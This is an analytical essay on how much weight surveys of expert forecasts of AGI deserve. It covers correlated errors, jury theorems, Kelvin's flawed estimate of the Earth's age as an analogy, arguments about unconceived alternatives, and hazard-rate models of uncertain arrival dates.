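If one expert forecasts AGI for 2040 and another for 2060, their average forecast is 2050. If AGI arrives in 2050, each expert is wrong by ten years in opposite directions, and the average is exactly right. If it arrives in 2080, both forecasts are too early, by 40 and 20 years, and the average is wrong by 30 years. The average's squared error is 900, which equals the experts' mean squared error of 1,000 minus the variance of their forecasts, 100. Because variance is never negative, the average's squared error never exceeds the experts' mean squared error, but the average can still be far off.

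Reia and Fontanari tested averaging on almost 10,000 sets of professional economists' forecasts from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average beat most of the economists less than 70% of the time. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no shared bias, the average beat most of them almost every time. Real economists evidently make many of the same mistakes. The researchers also found that the average tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more, so the wide disagreement among AI researchers doesn't show that their errors cancel out.

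### How many independent experts a survey is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller group with independent ones. To find the size of the smaller group, suppose that every expert's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has variance

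nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n. The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Experts asked | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10 | 3.3 |
| no limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

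The equivalent number of independent experts, m, never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, however many experts answer. If r is 0.1, the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the first hundred responses would have been nearly as informative.

Adding more people like those already in a survey this large improves it by almost nothing. If the correlation between researchers' errors is r = 0.3, another 2,778 researchers would raise m, the effective number of independent forecasters, by about 0.001. One equally accurate forecaster whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise m from 3.3 to 4.3 if her answer received a little under a quarter of the weight.

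In other fields, experts' judgements are often closely correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, thirteen employees of *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. We can't put these figures directly into the formula, because they are correlations between judgements and r is the correlation between errors. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree without making any errors.

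Nobody can yet calculate r for the date of AGI, since measuring the experts' errors requires knowing the right date. Even that one date would not be enough, because estimating r takes many resolved questions to see whether experts tend to be wrong in the same direction. The closest evidence so far comes from four AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on all four, which suggests that r is above zero, but we can't tell from four results in one burst of progress whether it is nearer 0.1 or 0.5.

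### Juries and common causes

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. For AI, the question might be whether AGI will arrive by 2100. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

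Now suppose all the voters rely on the same evidence, which has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being misleading. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right if the evidence is sound and a 20% chance if it is misleading, so a single voter is right (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 60% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right, if errors are independent | Majority right, with shared evidence |
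|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 2,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When everyone relies on the same evidence, a large enough group is right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading. Adding more people cannot raise the group's accuracy above 80%, the reliability of the evidence.

AI researchers fill in their questionnaires separately, but they can still share an error because they have read many of the same papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because no vote influences another. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in many expert panels the members' opinions depend on the truth only through evidence they share. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent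 opinions?*, likewise argue that the kind of independence opinions can have depends on factors such as commonly perceived evidence.

Voters' errors might well be independent once we account for the evidence they share. But the theorem would then require each voter to be more likely right than wrong given that evidence, which is false whenever the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that independence and competence can almost never be justified together. It still considers it plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but not that very large groups are infallible.

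### Where AI researchers could get the same error

People who expect little from AI have less reason to make a career of it, so researchers may be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. A survey of published authors can't test this, because it leaves out people who chose other careers.

AI Impacts compared the researchers who responded with those it invited. Women made up about a tenth of those invited and were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond. Correcting for this would change roughly 3% of the sample, so even if women's forecasts were 20 years later than men's, the average date would move by less than a year. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Since they expect HLMI sooner, more responses from them would have made the average forecast slightly earlier.

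Some researchers decline AI surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear AI will end humanity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks few researchers refuse for this reason. A tiny informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents, and she doubts the figure is that high.

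**Common training.** Experts who learned the same methods may have learned the same mistakes. Forecasts from respondents who first studied in Asia differed by 11 years from those of the rest, which suggests that background affects forecasts. But this doesn't show how much the training both groups share affects their forecasts. Measuring that would require comparing them with people who know a lot about AI but came to it another way, such as neuroscientists or historians of technology.

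Experts can share an error when they rely on the same published evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how survey participants saw AI progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The release may have been a good reason for forecasters to change their minds, but if a fluent chatbot is poor evidence of how close AGI is, it misled many of them in the same direction.

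Experts who follow different evidence may still reach the same conclusion. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between pieces of information strongly affects how closely experts agree. If two experts each follow a single indicator, and the indicators have a correlation of 0.8, their judgements will also have a correlation of 0.8 unless random error lowers it. Spending on AI, the computing power used for training, and test scores have risen together in recent years, so a researcher who watches spending and one who watches test scores are less independent than they seem.

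**Deference to prominent forecasters.** *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* points out that most people don't have time to form their own view of AI timelines, and asks them to name the person whose view they have adopted. Otherwise, one forecast that nine other people repeat can look like ten forecasts.

In October 2022, 91 users of online forums on AI risk and effective altruism said whom they relied on for AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for estimating timelines from the computing power of brains. Even those who named themselves may have been less independent than they thought. One respondent later admitted that what had seemed like their own view was a mixture of other people's dates and the general mood. But these were volunteers from a small community, so their answers don't show how often the thousands of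 researchers in the AI Impacts surveys defer to anyone. Few of those researchers had thought extensively about the question. The rest might have repeated a date they had heard, which would increase r, or made a quick guess of their own, which would reduce it.

People who defer to a prominent forecaster also adopt that person's mistakes. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most responsible for popularising worries about AI, expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post deliberately collects his poor predictions, and he was in his early twenties when he made this one, so it isn't a fair measure of his whole record. But anyone who had adopted his date would have been wrong too. The post also warns of "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves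 deferring, though it is about the risk from AI, not the date of AGI.

Incentives may also bias forecasts. A company that is raising money benefits if investors expect AGI soon, while an academic who fears looking foolish may prefer a later date. These pressures could partly cancel out across the field, but neither the company nor the academic will lose anything if a forecast for 2090 turns out wrong. AI Impacts compared respondents from industry and academia on another question, and in both groups the median chance of human extinction or something similar was at least 5%. This is weak evidence that employers don't determine what researchers say about risk, and it doesn't show whether employers affect the dates.

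### When a consensus rests on knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when an outsider who can't check a claim may believe it because the experts agree. His answer is that knowledge has to be the best explanation of their agreement. Luck, a shared bias or a convenient arrangement must be worse explanations. He thinks this is likely when a consensus meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

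1. The experts mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same standards of evidence.
2. Several different kinds of evidence support the claim, and none seems to contradict it.
3. The experts are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, employers and interests.

Experts with different biases can still share an error, because their biases can all push the same way. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to promote a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall deliberately infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself, and he later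 shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

Miller illustrates the need for social diversity with an imaginary case. Several kinds of study all find that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer, and then it emerges that tobacco companies, which share an interest in that finding, paid for all of them.

Experts don't agree on when AGI will arrive, so Miller's conditions can't support a consensus date. They could more plausibly support the claim that AGI will probably arrive before 2100, since the typical LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then.

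AI researchers only moderately meet the first condition on this claim. They largely agree on how to judge whether a system performs well on a test, but not on how to forecast when machines will do all human work. The 69-year gap between their answers about tasks and about occupations suggests that they don't fully agree on what the claim means either. Miller discusses the worry that a poll can find agreement among people who understood the question differently. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by having test respondents think aloud as they answer draft questions, which helps with unclear wording but hasn't removed the gap.

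The claim doesn't fully meet the second condition either, because estimates based on computing power and estimates based on past insights differ by centuries.

The AI Impacts respondents live in many countries and work in both universities and companies. But they all published at one of six venues, and about nine in ten of those invited were men. The LEAP panel is broader because it isn't limited to AI researchers.

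So AI researchers' agreement that AGI will probably come this century meets Miller's conditions only in part. Miller stresses that a consensus can be true without meeting them. The researchers may have excellent reasons, but an outsider has to judge those reasons directly, because the number of researchers who accept them adds little evidence.

### Two groups with nearly the same date

A defender of the forecasts can point out that superforecasters, who have different careers from AI experts and a record of accuracy on other subjects, made similar predictions. In the 2026 LEAP survey, both groups gave the same probability that AGI will arrive this century. If it does, their median arrival years were 2050 and 2047.

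This agreement is weaker evidence if the experts would probably have agreed even if they were wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Miller discusses, gives the example of followers who believe whatever their guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether or not he was right.

Suppose a reader is 60% confident that the experts' date is roughly right, and that the superforecasters have a 90% chance of giving a similar date if it is. If the superforecasters worked independently, they might have only a 30% chance of giving a similar date when the experts are wrong, so their agreement would raise the reader's confidence from 60% to 82%. But if they relied on the same sources as the experts, they might have an 80% chance of repeating their error, and their agreement would raise her confidence only to 63%.

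The superforecasters probably rely on many of the same sources as the experts. Good forecasters look up what specialists think, and both groups can see the public evidence about AI. Both also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, as we would expect if they share errors. The superforecasters underestimated it by more, so the groups weren't simply copying each other. Together they provide more evidence than one group would, but less than two independent groups would, and nobody knows how much less.

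The nearly identical medians are also weaker evidence than they look because a median doesn't show the reasons behind the forecasts. Two people can both say "about 2050" when one expects computing power to be enough and the other expects two more breakthroughs. Their agreement supports the date more if they reached it for different reasons than if both relied on the same computing trend. We would therefore learn more from comparing the reasons that experts and superforecasters give than from finding a third group with a median near 2050.

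### Beliefs that are shared because they are true

Experts may share a belief because it is true. Nearly all medical researchers believe that HIV causes AIDS. They learned this from the same literature, and each relies on other people's experiments, but their agreement is still good evidence. Members of a group can divide the work and correct one another's mistakes, so they may know more than they would alone, even though their opinions are no longer independent. Miller makes this objection to Goldman's demand for independence.

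The same could be true of AI researchers. Almost all of them believe that machines can do whatever brains do, and if that is true, sharing the belief introduces no error into their forecasts. The r in Clemen and Winkler's formula measures how strongly experts' errors are correlated, and it can be low even when the experts largely agree. Agreement among forecasters therefore doesn't by itself show that their forecast is wrong.

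Medical researchers have tested their shared belief in many ways, and patients would keep dying if it were badly wrong. AI researchers have had no such test of their beliefs about the late twenty-first century. Their agreement could reflect knowledge or a common mistake, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

A shared mistake could make the forecasts too early or too late, so correlated error is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, not to shift it towards a critic's preferred date. If the correlation between any two experts' errors (r) is about 0.1, the range should be about as wide as if ten equally well-informed people had answered with independent errors.

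## Possibilities that no expert has yet considered

Experts can share an error because none of them has thought of the right answer. An unconceived alternative is a possibility that fits the evidence but that no one has yet formulated. A critic can name a doubtful assumption and give it a probability, but nobody can do this for an unconceived alternative, because anyone who could name it would already have conceived it. The argument that such alternatives exist therefore has to rest on past cases, not on examples from today's AI forecasts.

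Lord Kelvin made both kinds of mistake when he estimated the age of the Earth. He knowingly assumed that the Earth's interior is solid, and defended that assumption. He was also unaware of the process that makes the Sun shine.

### How Kelvin dated the Earth

Rock gets hotter with depth, from which Kelvin inferred that the Earth had once been molten and was still losing heat. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares his model to a roast turkey moved from the oven to a freezer. The outer centimetre cools in about five minutes and the outer two centimetres in about twenty, because the time grows with the square of the depth. As the cold layer thickens, the temperature just under the skin rises less steeply with depth, so someone who finds the turkey can use the steepness to work out how long it has been in the freezer.

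Kelvin treated the Earth as a uniform solid that started at a single temperature T and whose surface then stayed at zero degrees. Heat spreads through such a solid according to

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the temperature at depth x and time t. The thermal diffusivity, κ, measures how quickly temperature differences even out in the rock. Eremenko (2021), in *Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth*, solves the equation and finds that the temperature gradient at the surface is G = T/√(πκt). Rearranging gives the age:

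t = T²/(πκG²).

Kelvin took T to be about 3,900 °C, based on experiments with melting rock. His diffusivity was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s and his gradient was 36 °C per kilometre, or 0.036 °C per metre. So

t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.036²) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds,

which is about 99 million years. Kelvin's own figure, in *On the secular cooling of the earth* (1862), was 98 million.

Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 million and 400 million years old. He gave a wide range because measured underground temperature gradients differed greatly from place to place and, he admitted, scientists knew little about how very hot rock conducts heat. The true age, about 4.5 billion years, is eleven times his upper limit.

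The estimate would have been wrong even with more accurate inputs. With today's best values, the same formula gives 24 to 96 million years. In the teaching exercise *Earth Cooling*, del Rosario (2019) varies the uncertain inputs by a factor of 1.2 in each direction and still gets ages that are far too low. Varying them by a factor of three is enough to reach the true age, but he points out that one would need a reason to believe the inputs are that uncertain.

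Better measurements moved Kelvin's estimate further from the truth. By the 1890s, laboratory work had shown that a typical basalt melts at under 1,200 °C. Kelvin's formula squares the starting temperature, so a lower melting point greatly reduces the estimated age. The American geologist Clarence King used the new data, adjusted for pressure, to estimate an age of 24 million years. Kelvin wrote that his new result was close to King's in an 1895 letter, reproduced in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*.

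### How Perry got billions of years

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the main flaw in Kelvin's reasoning in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published in *Nature* in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep interior as slowly as it does through the crust. If the interior flows, hot material keeps rising to the underside of the crust, so the cold layer stops getting thicker and the temperature gradient at the surface stays steep for much longer.

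A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a solid lid of thickness L = 50 km covers a well-mixed interior. The gradient through the lid is the interior temperature divided by L, so today's 36 °C per kilometre implies an interior at 1,800 °C. The age of the Earth is then the time the interior took to cool from 3,900 °C to 1,800 °C. If rock stores the same amount of heat per cubic metre everywhere, that time is

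t = (LD/κ) ln(T/(GL)),

where D is the Earth's volume divided by its surface area, about 2,100 km. The answer is about 2.2 billion years, or 22 times Kelvin's, from the same T, κ and G. Perry's own calculation for a 50-kilometre lid allowed any age up to two or three billion years.

Perry also showed that Kelvin's estimate could be too low even if the interior was solid. Burchfield reports in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975) that Perry found an interior conducting heat ten times as well as the crust would multiply the estimate by 56. Perry argued that Kelvin couldn't set a maximum age for the Earth as long as such conditions were possible, though he didn't claim to know that they existed. Kelvin replied with measurements showing that hot rocks conduct heat no better than cool ones and often worse. This was a good answer to the idea of higher conductivity, but it didn't address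 the possibility that material in the interior flowed.

Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the Earth's response to tides showed that much of it is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could resist a force that lasts for hours and still give way to one that lasts for a billion years. Kelvin himself had a demonstration of this behaviour, in which bullets placed on shoemaker's wax sank through it over several months. He used it to explain how light might travel through space, but never applied it to the Earth.

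### Radioactivity and the Sun

Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would have barely changed his answer, although the usual explanation of his mistake, which Ord and colleagues also give, is that he didn't know about this heat. Radioactivity produces about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but that heat is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. In Kelvin's model, heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres could reach the surface in 100 million years, and that layer contains about 5% of the mantle's volume. *Terrestrial planet surfaces and interiors* (2024) agrees that convection, the circulation of hot material, is what brings the estimate closer to the age found by radiometric dating.

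Perry's argument led Kelvin to concede that underground heat alone might allow an age of 4,000 million years. Kelvin still believed in a young Earth because he thought the Sun could not have shone for more than about 100 million years. According to *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (2016), he had once named only three conceivable sources of the Sun's heat: heat left over from a hot beginning, chemical reactions, and falling meteors. He rejected the first two. He later preferred the energy released when the Sun's own material fell together, but like the meteors' energy, this came from gravity. The real source is nuclear fusion, which was not on his list.

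Stacey (2000) argues in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited* that Kelvin's estimate for the Earth would have carried little weight if it hadn't resembled the one for the Sun. In Stacey's account, the conflict with geology ended only when physicists recognised fusion in the 1930s. The two calculations went wrong for different reasons, so their agreement was largely luck, though King had thought it put the burden of proof on anyone who proposed a much older Earth.

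| What Kelvin assumed | Alternatives he considered | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Values of T, κ and G | A range of values | Age still under 100 million years |
| No lasting heat source inside the Earth | Chemical heat, which he rejected | Almost none |
| The interior does not flow | A liquid interior, which he rejected | Age of up to 2–3 billion years |
| Gravity powers the Sun | Leftover heat and chemical reactions, which he rejected | Removes the limit of about 100 million years |

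Only fusion was a fully unconceived alternative. Kelvin's contemporaries had already discussed whether the Earth's interior was fluid, so he could have given that some probability. No one in the 1860s could have given fusion a probability, except as part of "something we haven't thought of".

### The people who doubted Kelvin

Many geologists thought Kelvin was wrong before anyone could explain why. In 1878 T. Mellard Reade showed that small changes to Kelvin's data and conditions could put the Earth's age anywhere from 25 million to 1.6 billion years, though by 1893 he had accepted 100 million. Archibald Geikie, who had long supported the figure of 100 million, objected when physicists kept lowering it. He told the British Association in 1892 that they must have made some false assumption, but that he couldn't say which. Osmond Fisher argued that currents in a fluid interior would mean the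 Earth was older than Kelvin had calculated.

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin came closest to finding the gap in the solar argument. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), he complained that Kelvin hadn't considered any alternative to an Earth that began as a white-hot liquid. He also identified where the physicists' list of energy sources might be incomplete, suggesting that atoms might contain enormous energies and that conditions at the centre of the Sun might release some of them. He had no theory of how this would happen.

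Perry's explanation had little influence even though it appeared in a leading journal. American Scientist suggests that most people interested in the Earth's age couldn't follow it, and that Perry admired Kelvin too much to keep pressing the point. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted they didn't understand the argument. Experts can keep overlooking a possibility even after someone has published it.

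### Where the comparison with AI fails

Geologists such as Geikie could tell that something was wrong with Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age because rock layers and fossils seemed to need more time than it allowed. AI forecasters have no such record to compare with their forecasts for 2150, so they may have no warning if they have missed something important.

Another difference, which favours the forecasters, is that the AI surveys collect probabilities, whereas Kelvin set limits on the age of the Earth. The typical LEAP expert gives a 20% chance to "not this century", and some of that may already allow for the unknown. Forecasters can also revise their dates as evidence arrives.

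Kelvin's case is famous because he was wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often experts make this kind of mistake. His cooling model works well elsewhere. It explains the depth of most of the ocean floor, and geologists have learned about movement in the mantle by studying why it fails for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years. Estimating how often experts overlook the right answer would require a larger sample of scientific theories, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

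### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for a pattern in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. This is reliable only if the true theory is among those they considered.
2. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of the time supported about as well as their own, and that later scientists accepted.
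3. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious possibility.
4. So there are probably serious alternatives to some of today's fundamental theories that nobody has conceived.

One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered another possibility, that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. The evidence available to Darwin didn't rule this out, and biologists later accepted it.

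Kelvin reasoned the same way about the Sun when he listed three sources of heat and kept the one he couldn't reject. A long-range AI forecaster does this too if she lists the things that could prevent AGI by 2300, finds each of them unlikely, and concludes that AGI is nearly certain. She can trust that conclusion only as far as she can trust her list to be complete.

The usual reply is that modern scientists search more widely. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific output has doubled every fifteen to twenty years or so, so most scientific work dates from after the mid-twentieth century. Theories that have survived this additional scrutiny may be safer than Darwin's was. AI also has thousands of researchers, many of whom would become famous by finding a route to AGI that everyone else had missed.

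Stanford answers that a larger profession doesn't necessarily explore more ideas. Peer review and competition for grants favor projects that established scientists already find promising, so a thousand researchers may all examine the same few possibilities. The neglect of Perry also suggests that even when someone finds an alternative, other experts may not take it seriously.

The reply about wider searching is stronger for short-range forecasts than for long-range ones. Hardware engineers constantly test the ideas behind next year's chips, and a forecast that extends a measured trend by two years doesn't need a complete list of possible futures, whereas a forecast for 2300 comes much closer to needing one. More researchers can improve today's list of routes to AGI, but they can't examine social or technical conditions that don't exist yet. Stanford's argument was about scientific theories,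 though, and it includes no figure for how often long-range forecasts fail because of possibilities nobody considered.

### Popper and Deutsch on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper went further and argued that some unconceived possibilities must stay out of reach. His target was historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. By his own account, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had shown by 1935 that historicism was a poor method, and only later found a way to refute it. The refutation, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), goes roughly like this:

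1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, no one can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is easy to accept for AI, because AGI would itself be a product of new knowledge. Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Popper's reason for it, according to an article in Mises Wire, is that if we could predict what scientists will know in the future, we would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge. In 1862, for example, nobody could have predicted the theory of nuclear fusion in detail without already having the theory.

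Popper thought some prediction was possible. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, which defends him, considers the objection that astronomers and climate scientists already make long-run predictions. Popper can accept those predictions when new knowledge wouldn't change the outcome. An astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2300 because no discovery on Earth is likely to move the Moon. A climate scientist can say how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a certain path, without predicting which energy technologies people will invent.

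The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that when an outcome depends on knowledge people have yet to create, we can't list the possible outcomes and so can't assign them probabilities. He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims about what nobody can yet know. He points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they didn't consider them unlikely. He contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette, in which a player knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but not which outcome will occur.

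If Deutsch is right, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is a prophecy, and collecting more forecasts can't turn it into a prediction.

### Predicting a solution without knowing it

Experts can predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the human genetic code within about fifteen years. They finished in 2003, partly because engineers had since built much faster sequencing machines. The planners had correctly predicted that the technology would improve enough, though they hadn't predicted the design of those machines.

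This is a good answer to the proof of Popper's second premise. "Someone will find a proof by 2100" doesn't contain the proof, so a person can have reason to believe it without already knowing the proof. It also answers part of Deutsch's objection. "AGI arrives by 2100" and "AGI does not arrive by 2100" cover every possibility, including those that nobody has imagined. A forecaster can give probabilities to these two outcomes without listing the ways each could come about.

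In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) likewise holds that Popper's critique goes too far. He sets out which forms of prediction seem possible, and in what sense researchers can make falsifiable claims about the long-run future. A forecast with a clear deadline seems falsifiable, since someone who says that AGI will certainly exist by 2100 will be wrong if it doesn't.

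A person who predicts that a problem will be solved needs some reason to think that a solution exists and that people will find it. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a general method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, so anyone who had predicted that mathematicians would find one was wrong.

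AGI is a safer prediction than Hilbert's method was, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible. But its arrival is harder to date than the completion of the genome project, whose planners had a working technique and knew roughly how much DNA was left to sequence. AI researchers don't know how much work remains. The reply to Popper is therefore another reason to trust forecasts of whether AGI will arrive more than forecasts of when.

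A forecaster can reasonably expect a solution and still be unable to say whether societies will permit people to use it, because that can also depend on the details of the unknown solution. A ban would be hard to enforce if the missing idea allowed AGI to run on an ordinary laptop, but a single government might be able to stop it if it needed a machine that cost a tenth of the world's income.

### Which way the error points

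Stanford's and Popper's arguments give a reason to hold long-range forecasts with less confidence. The correction for a doubtful assumption works here too, unless the forecaster has already allowed for the unknown. Suppose we think there is a 15% chance that something nobody has considered will decide whether AGI arrives by 2100, and that we would give AGI a 50% chance in that case. Both figures are invented. The typical LEAP expert's 80% would become

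(0.85 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.50) = 75.5%.

The same adjustment would lower a 99% forecast to about 92% and raise a 5% forecast to about 12%. A sceptic who is sure that AGI won't come this century therefore also has to become somewhat less confident.

Surprises in research can speed up progress as well as delay it. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament were surprised by how quickly AI improved. Good evidence that overlooked factors will mostly cause delays would be a reason to lower the 50%, but Popper's and Stanford's arguments don't provide any.

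In the dispute over the age of the Earth, some estimates were too low and others too high. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history might have lasted ten billion years, more than twice the true figure. A reader who rightly distrusted Kelvin's estimate but adopted Ramsay's would also have been wrong.

Lower confidence also makes an estimate less useful. In 1893 the geologist W. J. McGee proposed that estimates of the Earth's age should include a safety factor like those engineers use for bridges, but one that grows much larger for the distant past. His best estimate was six billion years, with limits of 10 million and five trillion. The true age is well within his range, but the upper limit is 500,000 times the lower one, which made the range almost useless to a geologist trying to date a layer of rock.

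## Estimating a date when the evidence runs out

McGee's range for the age of the Earth included almost every possibility, but it didn't show how likely each part was. A forecaster who admits she may be missing something about AGI has the same problem, because she still has to spread her probability over decades she knows very little about. Her forecast for the far future depends mainly on how much weight she gives to views she thinks are probably wrong.

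### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If AGI has a constant hazard of h, the chance that it is still missing after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. When h is small, this is very close to

S(t) = e^(−ht),

which is easier to work with. The graph of S(t) is a survival curve, like the curves that show how many people in a group are still alive at each age. With a hazard of 3% a year, S is 41% after 30 years, 5% after a century and about 0.01% after three centuries.

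A timeline can be converted into hazards, where the hazard for a year is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't already. The 2026 LEAP survey implies that the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These correspond to average hazards of 1.7% a year up to 2039, 2.6% from 2039 to 2050, 2.7% from 2050 to 2065 and 2.0% from 2065 to 2100. The hazard therefore rises until the middle of the century and then falls.

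### A fast view and a slow view

A falling hazard can come simply from being unsure which hazard is right. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a fast view, on which AGI has a hazard of 3% a year, and 10% to a slow view, on which the hazard is 0.1%, perhaps because AGI needs ideas that people rarely have. Her survival curve is the weighted average of the two:

S(t) = 0.9e^(−0.03t) + 0.1e^(−0.001t).

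If AGI hasn't arrived after t years, Bayes' rule gives the weight she should now put on the slow view:

w(t) = 0.1e^(−0.001t) / S(t).

After 30 years, the top of this fraction is 0.097 and S is 0.463, so w is 21%.

| Years without AGI | Chance of getting that far | Weight on the slow view | Hazard in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 46% | 21% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 14% | 67% | 1.1% |
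| 300 | 7.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

All but about 0.01 percentage points of the 7.4% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years comes from the slow view. If the forecaster halved that view's initial weight to 5%, the 7.4% would fall to 3.7%, while the chance of AGI within 30 years would rise only from 54% to 57%. Doubling the fast view's hazard to 6% would instead raise the chance of AGI within 30 years from 54% to 75% and leave the 7.4% unchanged. Two people could therefore resolve a disagreement about the next few decades and still learn almost nothing about the chance that AGI takes more than 300 years.

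The slow view's own hazard matters as well. At 0.2% a year, the chance of no AGI in 300 years would be 5.5%.

Using the average of the two hazards, 2.71%, for every year would give a 0.03% chance of no AGI after 300 years, which is about 250 times too low.

Demographers and economists worked out this result long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity in Individual Frailty on the Dynamics of Mortality* (1979), James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard showed that a group's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's does, because the frailer members tend to die first and the survivors are increasingly robust. The fast view in the AGI example corresponds to the frailer members.

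The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in 1998 for uncertain discount rates, which economists use to work out what future money is worth today. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, £100 due in a century is worth about £19 today, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% case. Using the midpoint of 3% would give only £5. Weitzman concluded that people should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate.

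### What a person in 2126 should think

Each year without AGI is evidence against the fast view. One such year is only about 1.03 times as likely on the slow view as on the fast one, but over a century the ratios multiply to about 18. A forecaster who gave the fast view a 90% probability in 2026 should therefore give it only 33% in 2126 if AGI still hasn't arrived. Her probability of AGI within the next 30 years should fall from 54% to 22%.

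This also applies to reading today's forecasts. A probability for 2150 covers two possibilities, that AGI has arrived by then or that it has failed to arrive for more than a century. If it has failed to arrive, today's most popular reasons for expecting it soon were probably wrong.

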